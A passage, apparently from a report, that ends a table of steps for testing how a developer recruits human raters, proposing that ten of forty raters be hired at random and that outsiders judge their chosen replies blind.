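| 7. Prompt a random half of the raters to reflect before they choose | Weak: prompts change how people reason, but may not improve their verdicts |
| 8. Compare the backgrounds and views of those who passed with those of all applicants | Indirect: questionnaire scores differ between groups |
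| 9. Hire 10 of the 40 at random from applicants who passed only steps 1 and 2 | None needed: this step tests the others |

The ten people in step 9 should do the same trial month as everyone else, but keep their places whatever their results. Patients, relatives and other outsiders should judge the replies the raters chose, without knowing who chose which. If the ten are as consistent as the other 30, and the outsiders find their choices equally acceptable, the developer can drop the interviews and most of the trial cases and spend the money on more raters.
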